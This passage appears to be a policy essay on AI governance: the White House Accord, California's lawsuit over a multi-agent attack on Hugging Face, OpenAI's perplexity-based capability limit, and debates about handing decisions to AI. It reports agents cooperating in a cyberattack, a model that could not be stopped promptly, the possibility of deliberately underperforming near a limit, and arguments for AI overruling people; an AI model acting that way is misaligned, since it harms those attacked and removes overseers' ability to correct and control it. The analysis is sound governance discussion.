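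Amodei notes that the Accord also advocates something like the embedded evaluators who have begun working at Anthropic. An auditor can compare a company's records with a standard, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access might see a problem that no standard covers. Companies admit both voluntarily, and only a law could stop them from later limiting what auditors and evaluators see.

According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. American courts generally treat a harm as foreseeable if somebody could have expected that kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the details. The state would not have to show that anyone expected 700 agents to cooperate, and it could point out that OpenAI's own safety framework had named cyberattacks as a danger. OpenAI could reply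 that it knew about the general danger but had misjudged what this model could do.

| Response | Legally binding? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | No | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | No | No court; the White House can apply political pressure |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The decision to have them is voluntary | Anthropic, except where a contract gives the evaluators rights |
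| California's suit | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles | A court |

The Accord's commitments could acquire legal force indirectly if companies wrote them into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to follow.

Lawsuits are slow and start only after the damage is done. But a judgment against OpenAI could change what every developer does before its next test, because it would make weak safeguards a financial risk. The Accord applies earlier and covers more companies, but missing its December deadline breaks no law.

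Cooperation between governments is also at an early stage. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI, and Amodei welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline can help each government notice trouble in the other country, but it does not let either stop the other's companies.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

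On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a short statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They describe human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want every leading company to promise the same.

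Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed people, and raise that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold on the way.

The limit is the newer part of the proposal. Unlike existing threshold commitments, it would hold back a model even if nobody had named a particular danger, so it would require much less foresight.

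It would need a good measure of capability instead, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way to express the prediction error, or loss, that developers track during pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores.

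Suppose that companies agreed to stop when perplexity had fallen 20% below today's level, a drop in loss of about 0.22. If METR's figures for OpenAI's loss are averages of −ln p, that drop would take about ten years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but about 17 months at the pace since early 2026. At the more recent pace, the companies would also have to agree within those 17 months on who checks the scores.

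Perplexity is a particularly poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were consistently worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token. By that measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could do very little of their work. A limit "relative to people" would need a different measure, such as which tasks people can still do or check.

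Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from reasoning at length (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify the scores. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. Even then, a developer near the limit would have a reason to make its model appear worse at predicting that kind of text.

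The statement recommends using other evaluations as well, and basing the first threshold on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible start, but it tests oversight more than control. OpenAI's monitor worked on 20 September, yet the company still could not stop the model promptly, so a developer should also have to show that its shutdown works.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, because OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point, but without a specific number or an enforcer it does not yet restrain anyone.

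OpenAI says that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this, since its teams cut precautions when no agreement binds them. The model also suggests that an agreement would do little unless someone could catch companies that cheat. Faisal notes that OpenAI's statement does not mention governments, which are the obvious candidates for that job. Altman has not ruled them out, though. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

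### Whether perfectly aligned AI could be beyond control

Altman and Brockman wrote in the statement that even if developers made AI perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They gave little argument for this, and whether it is true depends on what alignment means.

Keeping control of AI might mean that it does what people tell it to, including stopping when they ask. People would then have control in the everyday sense, but they might still not know when to use it.

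Suppose a city asks such a system to run its water supply, and the system redesigns the network in a way that no engineer can follow. The council can order it to stop at any time, but would have to ask the system itself whether the new network has a flaw, or whether the taps would still work after it stopped. The system would answer honestly, but a summary of such a complicated plan has to leave out most of the details, and the missing details may affect what the council decides.

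A patient depends on a surgeon in much the same way, and most patients would say the decision to operate was theirs. But patients can get a second opinion from another surgeon, while the council could get one only from another AI system, which it would also need some reason to trust.

Alignment might instead mean that AI does what is good for people. Such a system could overrule them whenever it judged they were making a mistake. If it were always right, people would be better off but would have no control, like the well-treated horses and dogs in Butler's letter.

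In practice people would also have to find out whether a system was perfectly aligned. If it made a million important decisions a year and experts found nothing wrong in a random sample of 1,000, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its decisions were bad, which still allows for up to 3,000 bad ones. This assumes that the experts can recognise a bad decision, which they could not do with a system vastly beyond their understanding.

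The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described the same fear without referring to alignment. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his worry that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. Each part of finance now has some specialists who understand it and can explain one another's mistakes to a court or a parliament, even though few people understand the whole.

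Altman and Brockman's claim is therefore reasonable, at least for AI far more capable than people. But it creates a difficulty for their proposal, which would loosen the limit partly as confidence in alignment grows. If perfect alignment would not keep AI under control, better alignment cannot by itself justify loosening the limit. People would also need better ways to understand what AI is doing and to act on what they learn.

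### People who expect or favour a handover

Several people in the industry expect a handover, in which AI systems take over important decisions from people. In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this expectation a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture (2026), he explained that people do not agree the handover is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball urged his audience to reject this consensus. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

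In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation, soon after moving to San Francisco, with a man at a large AI company who thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. He expected it to rule people permanently and hoped it would have good intentions. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. This is one unnamed man's view, reported by someone who disagrees with him, though Teslo says such views are common in the city.

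Elon Musk has long predicted that people will become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, although he also supports technology that would connect brains to computers so that people can keep up. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon remarked that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. In his view, the organisations that have done best in recent decades are those that embraced the coming of powerful AI, and others end up following them whatever their original goals. His argument about companies is the same as Dafoe's about competing states.

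A smaller group thinks a handover could be good. An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to "philosophically reflective AIs", on the grounds that they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. It responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the present course could disenfranchise far more beings, because future digital minds might have no rights. It also suggests giving AI systems basic political rights.

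People have made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery, which lasted for thousands of years with the approval of many educated people. But someone would have to choose which AI systems were wise enough to take over. There is no agreed test of moral wisdom, so people who doubted their own judgement would have to rely on it for the most important choice of all. They might also be unable to reverse that choice, whereas people who keep control can still hand it over later. Waiting is therefore valuable unless the delay itself does great harm, and the essay's argument about digital minds is meant to show that it does.

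### The charge against Amodei and his reply

In November the dispute became a quarrel between companies. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The critics Mills named work for competitors. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither had named Anthropic in those remarks.

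Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That month Amodei also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay he had described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems hand out resources based on their judgement, derived from human values, of what makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

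The article also mentioned a company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it.

Amodei answered the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that autocracy would not be justified even if an autocrat governed more efficiently. Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Even with tasks, he thought companies might have to slow down or stop if automation caused severe job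 losses, or if AI was developing its successors without enough supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, although Castro says he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The charge as worded in Mills's headline was unfair. Giving up some decisions is very different from giving up free will, and as Mowshowitz observes, anybody who uses an AI agent to write code has already given up some decisions. Amodei's public statements do not support the charge about free will, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises Amodei, found his reply consistent with his earlier statements.

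Still, the distinction between tasks and government does not fit all of Amodei's earlier examples. Driving a car is a task, but deciding who gets what in an economy is a large part of governing, and a weapon that chooses its own targets is somewhere between the two. People could also lose much of their influence without anyone deciding to hand it over, if AI came to do nearly all the work of an economy and a civil service one task at a time. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

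People who accept handing decisions to AI often start with self-driving cars. They argue that once the figures show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about cars, because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and companies can count the deaths. But it still requires a lot of evidence. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

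The argument from cars supports handing over decisions that people can score and reverse, but it is much weaker for other decisions. Nobody can run a nuclear crisis thousands of times to compare AI with presidents. People also disagree about what a good tax system or school should achieve, so they have no measure like a death rate for judging which decisions were better.

Altman has rejected a gradual handover as a "terrible idea". In an earlier podcast interview he said people should "deeply control the future". According to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, observers took this as a reference to Amodei. The two men's stated positions are very close. Amodei complained that unnamed rivals were using phrases such as "human control and agency" as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while building much the same products. The rivals do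 have a commercial reason to object, since some AI leaders, Mills reports, fear that talk of a handover will feed a public backlash. That does not make their objection wrong, and OpenAI gave up more by pausing than it would have by adopting a slogan.

### Whether anybody has another plan

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know a handover would be deeply unwelcome but have no better idea, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". Except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. He says he would be glad if somebody found another workable alternative.

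He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to stay in control with AI's help. Aligned systems would monitor the others and stay ahead of any misaligned ones, keeping them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present course, so his proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce such a cap. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also publicly rejected the silent consensus, so not all of Anthropic's staff hold the view Mills described.

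Societies have found ways to hand over decisions without losing the final say. Many parliaments, for example, let a central bank set interest rates because they expect it to do so better than politicians facing an election. They can still change the law that gives the bank its power. People could hand decisions to AI in the same way and keep a few for themselves, such as who commands the armed forces and who may change an AI system's goals.

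Mowshowitz's objection applies to the last step of such an arrangement. A parliament can take back power from a central bank because its members understand roughly what the bank does and the bank cannot resist. With superintelligence, both conditions would be in doubt. A country that insisted on reviewing every important decision might also fall behind one that did not. He is therefore right that promising to keep the final say is not yet a plan. His argument is weaker for AI only somewhat more capable than people, because developers may still be able to check its work and switch it off.

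If companies enforced the limit that Altman and Brockman propose, they would not build superintelligence beyond a certain point, at least for a time. Altman and Brockman would then disagree with Mowshowitz mostly about where that point is and who would make companies stop there. Even Amodei, who opposes a pause, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

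In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

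This deals directly with the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union would have made concessions while the United States kept its bombs. This time the United States would make the first concession. That would be a gamble, because China could use the pause to catch up. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would try to slow China down and have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, at a pace that would depend largely on China.
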